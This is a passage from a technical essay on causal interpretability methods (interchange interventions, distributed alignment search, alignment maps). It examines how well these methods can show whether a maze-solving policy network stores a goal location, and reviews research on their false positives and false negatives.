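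| OpenVLA (*STAGE*) | Layer 16, from a run with a new target | Distance to the network's own action for that target | Closer in 37% of 100 examples, slightly further on average | Predicted action, taken from the network itself |
| Motus (Li and colleagues) | Predicted future, from a run with another instruction | Change in commands; shift towards the named block | 0.030 rad; 0.56 mm, possibly zero | First measure: only a change. Second: predicted direction |
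| Three person-following policies (Zlotnikov and colleagues) | Whole final decision state, or only the decoded rotation | Share of the effect of mirroring the rotation | 63–100%, or under 3% | Predicted change in the turn, taken from the network itself |
| Grid and four-legged agents (Kobayashi and colleagues) | No swap; a trained controller for each subgoal | Share of trials with all subgoals visited in order | Best near the middle layer | Predicted outcome of a whole route, not single actions |

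## Can a high score be wrong?

If a goal swap ever produces a high IIA in a policy network, that score alone won't show that the network uses a goal location, because a network that doesn't use one can score just as well. The most general way this can happen involves the alignment map, the function (such as the rotation in DAS) that re-expresses activations so that a researcher can swap part of them.

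### When the map does the work

With a flexible enough alignment map, even the lookup network in the corridor, with its one unit per picture, gets a perfect score. The map can re-express the 20 activations in any reversible way. Suppose it turns every coordinate into a label for the whole picture. A swap of the first coordinate then gives this:

```
              first coordinate       other coordinates
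base          mouse 3, cheese 5      mouse 3, cheese 5
source        mouse 1, cheese 2      mouse 1, cheese 2
after swap    mouse 1, cheese 2      mouse 3, cheese 5
```

No picture produces the combination in the last row, so the person building the map can choose which state of the 20 units that combination turns back into. They choose a state that triggers "left", the step from square 3 towards square 2. If they do the same for every pair, the IIA is 100%, but the route-finding takes place in the map, which is a table of correct answers.

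*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a map like this exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite. All 64×64 images do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state of the activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
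- Without any intervention, the network gives the same output as the algorithm on every input.

The proof builds the map layer by layer, much as in the corridor. There are more real numbers than inputs, so a single coordinate can hold a different label for every input. Unused states are also always available for the combinations that swaps create.

Because of the last assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that matches the network's ordinary behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the model in which the mouse always goes for the cheese, because the network's behaviour already contradicts it. The theorem would apply to a model with a switch that predicted every move, but also to any other model that made the same predictions using invented variables. The second assumption is less certain for the maze network, because layers that replace negative numbers with zero can lose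 information. The paper proves that this assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random parameters, and reports no violations in the small networks tested.

Even if a map exists, training may not find it, so the paper also reports DAS experiments that use a small reversible neural network in place of the rotation. The task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike. IIA was close to perfect at every layer with the nonlinear map, but with rotations it dropped sharply at the tested network's third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are no longer present in a usable form. The nonlinear map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random parameters.

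The results were more extreme for Pythia, a family of language models, on the task of completing sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random parameters, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

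However, an algorithm that only stores the first object's identity stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small to learn the solution that the theorem guarantees. The maps also scored poorly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing an alignment on new goal squares therefore also helps to answer this objection, since a table of memorised answers would have no entries for them.

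### The case for linear maps

Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, which can't store a table of answers. They justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. Another reason is that a typical layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so if a rotation can isolate a signal, the next layer could too. A nonlinear map with many layers may extract a signal that the rest of the network can't.

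The largest Pythia model in the experiment began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA from the start, while the linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. A good measure should follow accuracy like this, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no formal argument that linear maps are the right choice. It also reports that the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

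A restricted map can miss a goal variable, because some networks encode information nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues found this in recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols. A researcher who suspects a nonlinear goal variable has to use a more flexible map, and then can't easily tell whether the variable was already in the network or the map created it. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it.

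### A path that ordinary runs don't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that linear maps can mislead too. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* using three hidden units:

```
H1 = x,  H2 = 0,  H3 = x
output = 0·H1 + 2·H2 + 1·H3 = x
```

Only H3 does any work. H1 contains *x* but has no effect on the output, and H2 could affect the output but is always zero. Now take a base with *x* = 1 and a source with *x* = 5, and swap the direction halfway between H1 and H2:

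```
base         (1, 0, 1)    output 1
source       (5, 0, 5)    output 5
after swap   (3, 2, 1)    output 2·2 + 1·1 = 5
```

The output is exactly what a successful swap of *x* would give, even though H3 hasn't changed. H1 differs between the two inputs, and the swap put half of that difference into H2, which activated a path that the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues call H1 causally disconnected and H2 dormant.

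They looked for the same effect in the language model GPT-2, on the task with two names. DAS found a direction in one block of neurons that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in blocks that lie between two parts of a model that pass information to each other. But they don't reject swaps of directions altogether. They found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, and confirmed its role with further experiments.

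Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that the next weights map to zero and a part that they don't. If swapping only the second part has a much smaller effect than swapping the whole direction, they call the direction illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this test to H3, which both sides agree really carries *x*. The output after the partial swap is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would label H3 illusory. They argue that activations on real inputs will usually vary in some directions that later weights map to zero, and that this is not suspicious.

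The same calculation for the direction between H1 and H2 gives 2.6, so the misleading direction ranks above the real one. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales each part to length 1. This rescaling brings the output back to 5 for both directions, rather than making H3 look even worse as they expect, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output. Neither version of the test can distinguish the real direction from the misleading one in this example.

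They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The directions that Makelov and colleagues found in the blocks of neurons had an IIA of only 0–4.2%, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had used a different measure, how far the swap narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. The dormant path therefore produced a perfect IIA in the three-unit network but a very low one in GPT-2.

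The rest of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Someone who only wants to redirect a robot can use a dormant path, as long as it works reliably, but that path isn't evidence that the robot ordinarily uses a stored location to choose its actions. To support that claim, an experimenter should check that the swap acts through activations that also vary, and affect the action, in ordinary episodes. In the example, H2 fails this check because it is zero for every input.

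### Parasite features

That check would not catch the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues describe. In a parasite feature, the alignment map links two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs into two groups and one that changes the output. Unlike H2, the direction that changes the output can be active in ordinary runs.

When a researcher swaps a single coordinate under a linear map, the effect on the activations is:

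```
h_new = h_base + [ r · (h_source − h_base) ] · w
```

The swap measures the difference between source and base along *r*, then moves the activations along *w* by that amount. In a rotation, *r* and *w* must be the same direction. Other linear maps only require *r*·*w* = 1, so they can read along one direction and write along another. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can create a parasite if the distance between the two groups along the first direction is large enough relative to the spread within each group and the distance the activations have to move to change the output. A rotation can also create a parasite, but it can't amplify the difference, so the groups have to be further apart.

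Their first case study uses a link that no competent language model should have, in which the verb after a male subject should be "is" and the verb after a female subject should be "are". The researchers trained a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the coordinates, then swapped one coordinate. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so rotations alone may also mislead. For comparison, swapping real singular and plural subjects in Pythia-1B multiplied the odds by about 74.

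The second case study is more worrying because the variable is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. To add 18 and 11, they don't. If Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for the carry, swapping it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map could. It was tempting to conclude that the model has a carry variable and that rotations are too restrictive to find it. Sutter and colleagues ran three checks that suggest otherwise:

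- They retrained the map so that swapping the carry would change the answer by some other number from 1 to 9. This worked at least 96.6% of the time for every number, although a carry has nothing to do with adding 7.
- They deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. The model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces left it at 99.1%.
- They moved the activations to many points in this subspace and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. In the comparison with real singular and plural subjects, each sentence already lay in the region that produces its own verb.

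None of these checks is conclusive. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the part was unused. Llama might also encode a carry variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues admit that it is hard to define when two directions in a network are unrelated.

### A parasitic goal

A goal variable could be a parasite in the same way. Suppose the mouse is at a fork, and one layer of its network contains two numbers. The number *d* is −1 if the cheese is in the left half of the maze and +1 if it is in the right half, but no later layer uses it. The number *s* makes the mouse turn left if it is negative and right if it is positive. The network computes *s* from local patterns of walls and cheese, without using a goal location.

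In simple mazes, the mouse has to turn left to reach cheese on the left, so *d* and *s* are equal. Now suppose the alignment map uses *d* and *s* − *d* as its two coordinates, and the experimenter swaps the first:

```
d_new = d_source
s_new = d_source + (s_base − d_base)
```

If the cheese is on the left in the base and on the right in the source, *s* changes from −1 to +1 and the mouse turns right, as the agent model predicts. If the cheese is on the same side in both, nothing changes. The IIA is therefore 100%, even though the network doesn't use *d*. Pairs designed to detect a copied action won't reveal this, because the source's action doesn't appear in the formula.

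To expose the parasite, the experimenter can add base mazes with crossed paths, where the way to the left half starts with a right turn and vice versa. In such a maze with cheese on the left, *d* is −1 and *s* is +1. If the source's cheese is on the right, the agent model predicts a left turn, but the swap raises *s* to 3 and the mouse turns right. Changing the link's strength doesn't help, because *s* must move in the same direction as *d* in the simple mazes and in the opposite direction in the crossed ones. If the network had a real goal location and worked out the route in later layers, the swap would succeed in both kinds of maze.

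Other tests target the direction that the map reads, which here is *d*:

| Test | The network uses *d* as its goal location | The map has linked *d* to *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in simple and crossed mazes | Correct turn in both | Correct turn only in simple mazes |
| Change *d* and leave *s* alone | The turn changes as predicted | The turn stays the same |
| Erase *d* | The mouse has trouble reaching the cheese | The mouse reaches the cheese as before |

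Erasing *d* is the weakest of these tests for the real maze network because the network probably tracks the cheese in more than one way. The mouse might still reach the cheese after losing a location it normally uses.

The addition study's test with other numbers works like the control with arbitrary labels. In the maze, the experimenter would train a new map to make the mouse turn back whenever a swap moves the cheese to the other side. Success wouldn't prove that the goal variable is an artifact of the search, because the search might produce this arbitrary behavior even in a network that does represent a goal location.

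The held-out mazes should include some crossed ones. A real layer has thousands of directions, so the search may find a link that fits the crossed training mazes by chance.

### States that no maze produces

A swap combines parts of two runs, so it may produce a state that no input would. For example, suppose the ordinary activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that some swaps of individual neurons will leave the natural range unless that range is a box lined up with the neurons. It also compares ordinary and altered activations for three popular methods, including Boundless DAS, and finds that all three produce states outside the usual distribution.

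This will almost certainly happen in the maze network. When an experimenter swaps the 11 cheese channels, the other 117 channels keep any traces of the cheese in the base maze. The swapped state then has signs of cheese in two places, although an ordinary maze has only one piece.

The divergence is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. If *W* is the next layer's weight matrix, and *h* and *v* are the natural and unnatural parts of the activations, the layer computes *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* + *Wv*, so *v* makes no difference when *Wv* = 0. The divergence can also be harmless if it is too small to alter any later decision.

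An unnatural state is harmful if it triggers a computation that ordinary inputs never trigger. In the paper's example, an input belongs to class A if the sum of three units is positive, and to class B otherwise. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and ordinary B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B to a B input changes its class to A, as a researcher would hope. But for one of the two B inputs, the whole effect comes from the third unit, which is inactive for every ordinary input.

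An unnatural state can also cause errors that the experiment misses. In an extended version of the example, the final layer also receives a number from the context. Ordinarily, this number must reach 1 to produce a third class, C. The altered state is classified as A when the number is below 0.75 and as C when it is above, so the error appears only between 0.75 and 1. Similarly, a goal swap might work in every maze the experimenter tries but fail in mazes with a feature they didn't vary.

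How much a divergence matters depends on the claim. Two conflicting signs of cheese may not matter much if the claim is only that the cheese channels can affect the mouse's turn, but they matter more if the claim is that the mouse ordinarily uses those channels to find its way.

As a partial remedy, the paper adds a penalty to the training of the alignment map. For each swap, the researcher collects ordinary inputs whose variables have the values that the swapped state is supposed to have, and averages their activations to get a target, *h*_target. The map then has to keep the swapped state close to this target:

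```
L_total  = L_DAS + ε · L_target
L_target = ½ · ‖h_new − h_target‖² − ½ · cos(h_new, h_target)
```

In the experiment where Alpaca judges prices, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to ordinary ones without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial task, the researchers trained one map only on behaviour and another only on the penalty. Both had an IIA above 99%, but the distance between swapped and ordinary states was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second. The map trained on the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training.

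In the maze game, the experimenter can get the target without averaging. They can put real cheese in the base maze, on the square where the source has it, and record the activations. Even if they don't use the penalty, they could report the distance from this target alongside the IIA.

However, staying within the natural range is not enough. The paper notes that its penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways without ruling them out, and that it offers no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. In simple mazes, the penalty would miss the parasitic goal completely, because after the swap *d* and *s* are both +1, which is exactly what the layer contains when the cheese really is on the right.

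### Several algorithms for one network

Even if a swap works by a natural route, a different algorithm might fit the same network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another way is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

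Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and tried every way of matching their intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting what the neurons in them do. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

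They then trained many more networks on simple logical functions. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of matches, at least up to four functions.

These counts probably overstate the problem for a maze network. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four different inputs, so there are only 16 combinations of base and source on which a wrong algorithm could fail. The maze game has vastly more, and an experimenter can choose pairs for which particular rival algorithms predict different results. But a larger network also has more places where a rival algorithm could fit. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

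Some of this multiplicity is harmless for a claim about goals. If several sets of cheese channels each pass the test, the network may store the location more than once. It is a bigger problem if a different variable passes. For example, instead of a goal location, the network might compute the distance from every square to the cheese and have the mouse step to the neighbouring square with the smallest distance. This rule predicts the same moves as route-finding in every maze. If the base and source have the same walls, swapping the distances also gives the same result as swapping the goal location.

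The two models make different predictions only if the two mazes have different walls. The swapped distances would then describe routes through the source's maze and could send the mouse down the wrong branch. An experimenter who hadn't thought of the distance model might use only pairs with the same walls, get an IIA of 100%, and conclude that the network stores a goal location. The score would support that conclusion only over rivals that those pairs could rule out, which don't include the distance model. It would support "this is the agent's goal" even less, because that implies there is only one correct description.

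Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Similarly, a goal location and a set of distances are equally good for predicting where the mouse will go. The difference matters when editing the goal, because a single new location would work in any maze, while the distances would have to be recalculated for each one.

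Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter criteria for researchers who want a unique explanation. The explanation should account for all of the network's states, and anyone who leaves a component out should show that it has no causal role. In the maze network, an account based on the 11 cheese channels would also have to explain what the other 117 channels contribute to the mouse's choice.

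## Does a low score refute the agent model?

When a goal swap doesn't produce the predicted action, the fault may lie with the agent model, the chosen activations, the alignment map or the pair of episodes. Wu and colleagues therefore call a causal model a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the score from distributed alignment search doesn't show which part of the hypothesis is wrong. A low score counts against the agent model only after the experimenter has checked the other explanations.

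### One network, two scores

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with two hidden units. The network outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1:

```
h₁ = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂
h₂ = 0.05·x₁ + 0.50·x₂

output = true if h₁ + h₂ > 1
```

The network gets all four inputs right, and the obvious hypothesis is that *h*₁ carries *x*₁ and *h*₂ carries *x*₂. But six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the IIA is 81.25%. If the swaps had no effect, the IIA would be 75%.

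As in the rotated network used to introduce distributed alignment search, each unit also contains a little of the other input. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), copying *h*₁ gives 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, and the output wrongly stays "false". If we instead swap everything that *x*₁ contributes (0.45 in one unit and 0.05 in the other), the units hold 0.50 and 0.55, and the output is "true". With this alignment map, all 32 swaps succeed. The network and the causal model haven't changed, so the low score came entirely from the first map.

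### Several copies of the goal

Mueller illustrates redundancy with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls this kind of redundancy ubiquitous in biological and artificial networks. Mueller is more cautious, because several components usually add to an effect, and each then makes a measurable difference.

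The maze network also seems to track the cheese in channels other than the 11 cheese channels. If three groups of channels each recorded which branch the cheese is on, and later layers followed the majority, swapping any two groups would always change the turn, but swapping only one never would, even though all three carry the goal.

To check for this, the experimenter can swap several candidate groups at once. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Mueller suggests a greedy search, which keeps adding whichever component helps most. In the majority example, a greedy search that looks only at the chosen action would stall at the first step, since swapping any single group leaves the action unchanged. The experimenter should also look at the action probabilities, which may shift before the action does.

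Some components also act as backups, which affect the output only when another component fails. To find these, the experimenter has to repeat the search with the main component already overwritten.

A joint swap replaces more of the layer, so its success is evidence for a goal variable only on pairs where copying the source's action would give the wrong answer.

### The wrong layer

A network may represent a variable at one layer but not at a later one. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* reports tests on all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers. Swaps could transfer each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. Between those layers, the sum of the first two numbers transferred better than the other two-number sums, but never perfectly. An experimenter who tested only layer 11 might conclude that the network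 never represents the numbers separately.

The maze network's last convolutional layer has channels for directions of travel, so a goal swap there should fail even if an earlier layer holds the goal's location. The sweep should score the goal's square, its displacement from the mouse, and the next move at every layer. If the score for the square is high in the middle layers and falls as the score for the move rises, the network probably turns a location into a direction. If only the move scores well at any layer, that is stronger evidence against the goal model.

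### A code that a rotation can't separate

A network in the five-square corridor could store both positions in one unit, as the cheese's square plus a tenth of the mouse's square. With the cheese on 5 and the mouse on 3, the unit holds 5.3. A source with the cheese on 2 and the mouse on 1 gives 2.1. Copying that value into the unit changes both positions, so the network steps right instead of left as predicted. A rotation can't help, because there is only one number to rotate. Replacing only the whole-number part gives 2.3, and the network steps left.

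Csordás and colleagues found a code much like this in small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols. Networks with 48 and 64 units repeated 95% and 97% of sequences exactly, so they must have stored the symbols. Yet swapping linear subspaces for single symbols succeeded in 0% of tests, and swapping those for pairs of neighbouring symbols succeeded in 1%. The researchers noticed that the gates admitting new input closed gradually over the sequence, and guessed that the networks store each position at a different scale. Subtracting the old symbol's pattern at the right scale and adding the new symbol's worked in 83% and 87% of tests.

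They also ruled out the simpler explanation that the linear search doesn't work on such small networks. The search succeeded on control networks of the same sizes that didn't receive their own outputs as input.

A flexible nonlinear map can produce a high score by itself, so the experimenter should prefer a short explicit rule, like the one for scales, and test it on goal squares that weren't used to devise it.

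### Real cheese as a yardstick

Some failures are unrelated to the network's internals. The cheese in the source input may be on a square where the mouse would ignore real cheese, or the agent model may already mispredict moves made without any intervention.

Putting real cheese on the source's square in the base maze detects both problems. If the goal model predicts 50% of moves with real cheese and 48% after the swap, the swap has probably worked and the goal model is wrong about behaviour. If the figures are 95% and 48%, the model describes the behaviour well, and the experimenter should check for problems with the site, the map or redundancy. If none of these checks raises the score, the most likely explanation is that the internal hypothesis is wrong.

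### What later steps do with the edit

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares an edit that later steps use in their computation with edits that change only the answer or fail to change it.

The researchers fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on a puzzle in which a series of moves changes a state. Part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred, and the rest is a hidden bit that depends on their order. The model learned to write out the state after every move. The researchers then changed the model's activations at the token showing the current hidden bit to represent the opposite value, without changing the printed token.

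If the model uses those activations as its record of the state, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after a random edit of the same dimension. Two controls tested whether the edit had merely supplied an answer:

- Changing the next move changed the model's next state accordingly.
- Activations copied from a real run, in which a different next state followed, didn't bring that next state with them. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases.

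Models that hadn't learned to write out each state stayed at chance in the editing test. A probe could still read the hidden bit from them perfectly, because the bit was printed in the text.

The second experiment used ordinary models without such training. A prompt gave ten examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, followed by a new word. In the base prompt, the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples. They then copied the last token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled one. Copying them at every layer from the chosen one onward gave the right answer on all 64 prompts. Copying them at only one layer produced 1.4% of that gain in Qwen2.5-7B and −1.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

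Replacing every later layer copies the source's output almost by construction, so it is a generous yardstick. Shih and colleagues say the one-layer failure shows only that restoring this one token at this one layer is not enough. The model may represent the task at other tokens, spread it over several layers or compute it later. Later layers can also still read the shuffled examples in the text. The same explanations could account for GPT-OSS-20B's score of 0 out of 456 on single-layer swaps.

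Adding a large steering vector at the same layer did produce 54% and 82% of the full gain. But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts, and shrinking them to that size removed nearly all the effect. So an unnatural edit can produce the right answer when the model's own activations do not.

An experimenter should therefore check both the answer and what the later layers compute from the edit. In the maze, the experimenter can keep the transplanted values fixed and put the base mouse on different squares. If the values represent a place, the mouse should step towards it from every side, but if they represent a move, it will try to go the same way each time.

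The site may well hold the goal location despite a mediocre score if the mouse steps correctly from nearby squares but not from distant ones. The mistake is more likely to be in *f*, which assumes that the network can find a route of any length.

### A network that is known to have the variable

A failed search is more informative if the same search succeeds on a network known to contain a goal variable. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper, can produce one. For the maze, its loss would be:

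```
L(θ) = −(1/n) · Σ ln p_θ( aᵢ | bᵢ; H ← H(sᵢ) )
```

As in the loss for distributed alignment search, *a*ᵢ is the action the agent model predicts, but here the site *H* stays fixed and training changes the network's parameters θ. If the loss reaches zero on every pair, the agent model is an abstraction of the network. *CAuSE* uses the same kind of training to make its explanations follow a classifier's internal steps.

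One of Geiger and colleagues' experiments is close to a goal swap. A network takes a grid and a command such as "walk to the red circle" as input, and outputs a complete sequence of actions. Their causal model finds the target's square, computes its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent, and derives the route. They trained the network to store the two distances in separate halves of a 100-number state just before it starts producing actions. They did the same for the target's size, colour and shape at an earlier site.

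The tests used kinds of command or route that were missing from training. A success required every action in the sequence to match:

| Missing from training | Ordinary training: behaviour / IIA | Interchange training: behaviour / IIA | Interchange training plus probes: behaviour / IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 56.0% / 44.3% | 74.1% / 70.6% | 80.4% / 70.7% |
| Small cylinders | 41.7% / 35.6% | 65.7% / 65.2% | 74.8% / 75.3% |
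| Targets to the south-west | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 5.2% | 14.7% / 11.8% |
| Routes of 11 to 13 actions | 5.7% / 0.3% | 10.2% / 4.8% | 25.8% / 8.5% |

In the last column, the network also learned to make the variables readable by small classifiers. Interchange training raised the IIA in every row. But even a network trained to hold the distances at a known site scored only 5.2% when the target was to the south-west, where it could hardly produce a correct route. A low IIA there is weak evidence that the variable is absent.

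The network learned from example routes, without reinforcement learning, and its variables are a displacement and some properties of the target. The experiment therefore doesn't supply the missing IIA for a goal location in a reinforcement-learning policy.

Interchange training never swaps the activations outside the chosen site, so they can still contribute to the computation, which is a problem for a positive control. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) address this in *InterpBench* by also swapping the other components and penalising any change in the output. They used this stricter training to build 86 small transformers with known circuits for testing interpretability methods.

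For the maze policy, one could train a twin of the network on three objectives together: to match the original's actions on ordinary pictures, to act as the agent model predicts when the chosen channels change, and to keep its actions the same when everything else is swapped. The first two objectives will conflict unless the agent model fits the mouse's behaviour. The model in which the mouse always goes for the cheese would therefore have to be replaced by the switch model, or restricted to mazes where its predictions are right.

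Someone who doesn't know the site would then search the twin the same way as the original. If the search fails on the twin, its failure on the original is little evidence that the goal is absent. If the search reaches an IIA of 0.95 on the twin but stays at the no-effect baseline on the original, the original probably doesn't hold the goal in the twin's form. The original may still hold it in another form, so it would be worth building more twins, with three copies of the goal or with a code that mixes two scales.

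### Three models, one set of swaps

A low score for one model is easier to interpret next to its rivals' scores. Here the goal model, in which the mouse always heads for the cheese, is compared with the switch model and a reflex model. In the reflex model, the network has no destination, and the swapped activations hold a move prompted by walls and cheese near the mouse in the source input.

Consider a base maze with the mouse at a four-way junction. Its own cheese is to the left, the corner is to the right, and the source mouse's next step is down. The cheese in the source is either on a square that the base mouse would reach by going up or on the same square as in the base. The models then predict:

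| Source's cheese | Goal model | Switch model | Reflex model | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, where the switch model predicts pursuit | up | up | down | left |
| Up, where it predicts the corner | up | right | down | left |
| On the base's square | left | left | down | left |

Before running the swaps, the experimenter should write down:

1. The exact rule for each model, including the switch, which they fit to behaviour in other mazes.
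2. The held-out pairs, with enough of each kind to score separately.
3. The score that the search must reach on the twin network for a failure on the original to count.
4. The result that would reject each model, such as a success rate on any kind of pair whose 95% confidence interval lies wholly below 50%.

Shih and colleagues set such cutoffs in advance. When the model wrote its own sequence of states, they required 70% of edits to succeed. On one version of the puzzle, 66% succeeded, and they reported this as a failure.

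Here are invented results for 100 pairs of each kind:

| Source's cheese | Up | Right | Down | Left | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, pursuit predicted | 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Up, corner predicted | 15 | 70 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| On the base's square | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 0 |

The overall IIA is 0.62 for the goal model, 0.80 for the switch model and 0.05 for the reflex model. The rule rejects the goal model despite its overall score, because it succeeds in only 15 of the 100 pairs in the middle row, with a confidence interval of about 9% to 23%. The rule does not reject the switch model, whose lowest rate is 70%.

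These scores come from one fixed set of channels. If the experimenter trains an alignment map instead, each model needs its own search with the same budget, because a map trained only on the goal model's predictions would give that model an advantage.

### What a partial model may still claim

A rejected model may still describe the network correctly on some mazes. In their 2021 study of language networks, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap had the effect the causal model predicted. This standard is strict because a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same set.

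*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* relaxes the requirement that one causal model fit every input. The method assigns some inputs to one of several causal models and the rest to a trivial model that makes no claim about intermediate steps. It reports both the IIA and the share of inputs that the non-trivial models cover. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single models covered at most about half the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%.

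For the maze, the experimenter might claim that the network acts on the cheese's location when the cheese is within eight squares of the corner, and make no claim about cheese elsewhere. As with the switch's rule, the experimenter must choose the boundary using one set of mazes and test it on another.
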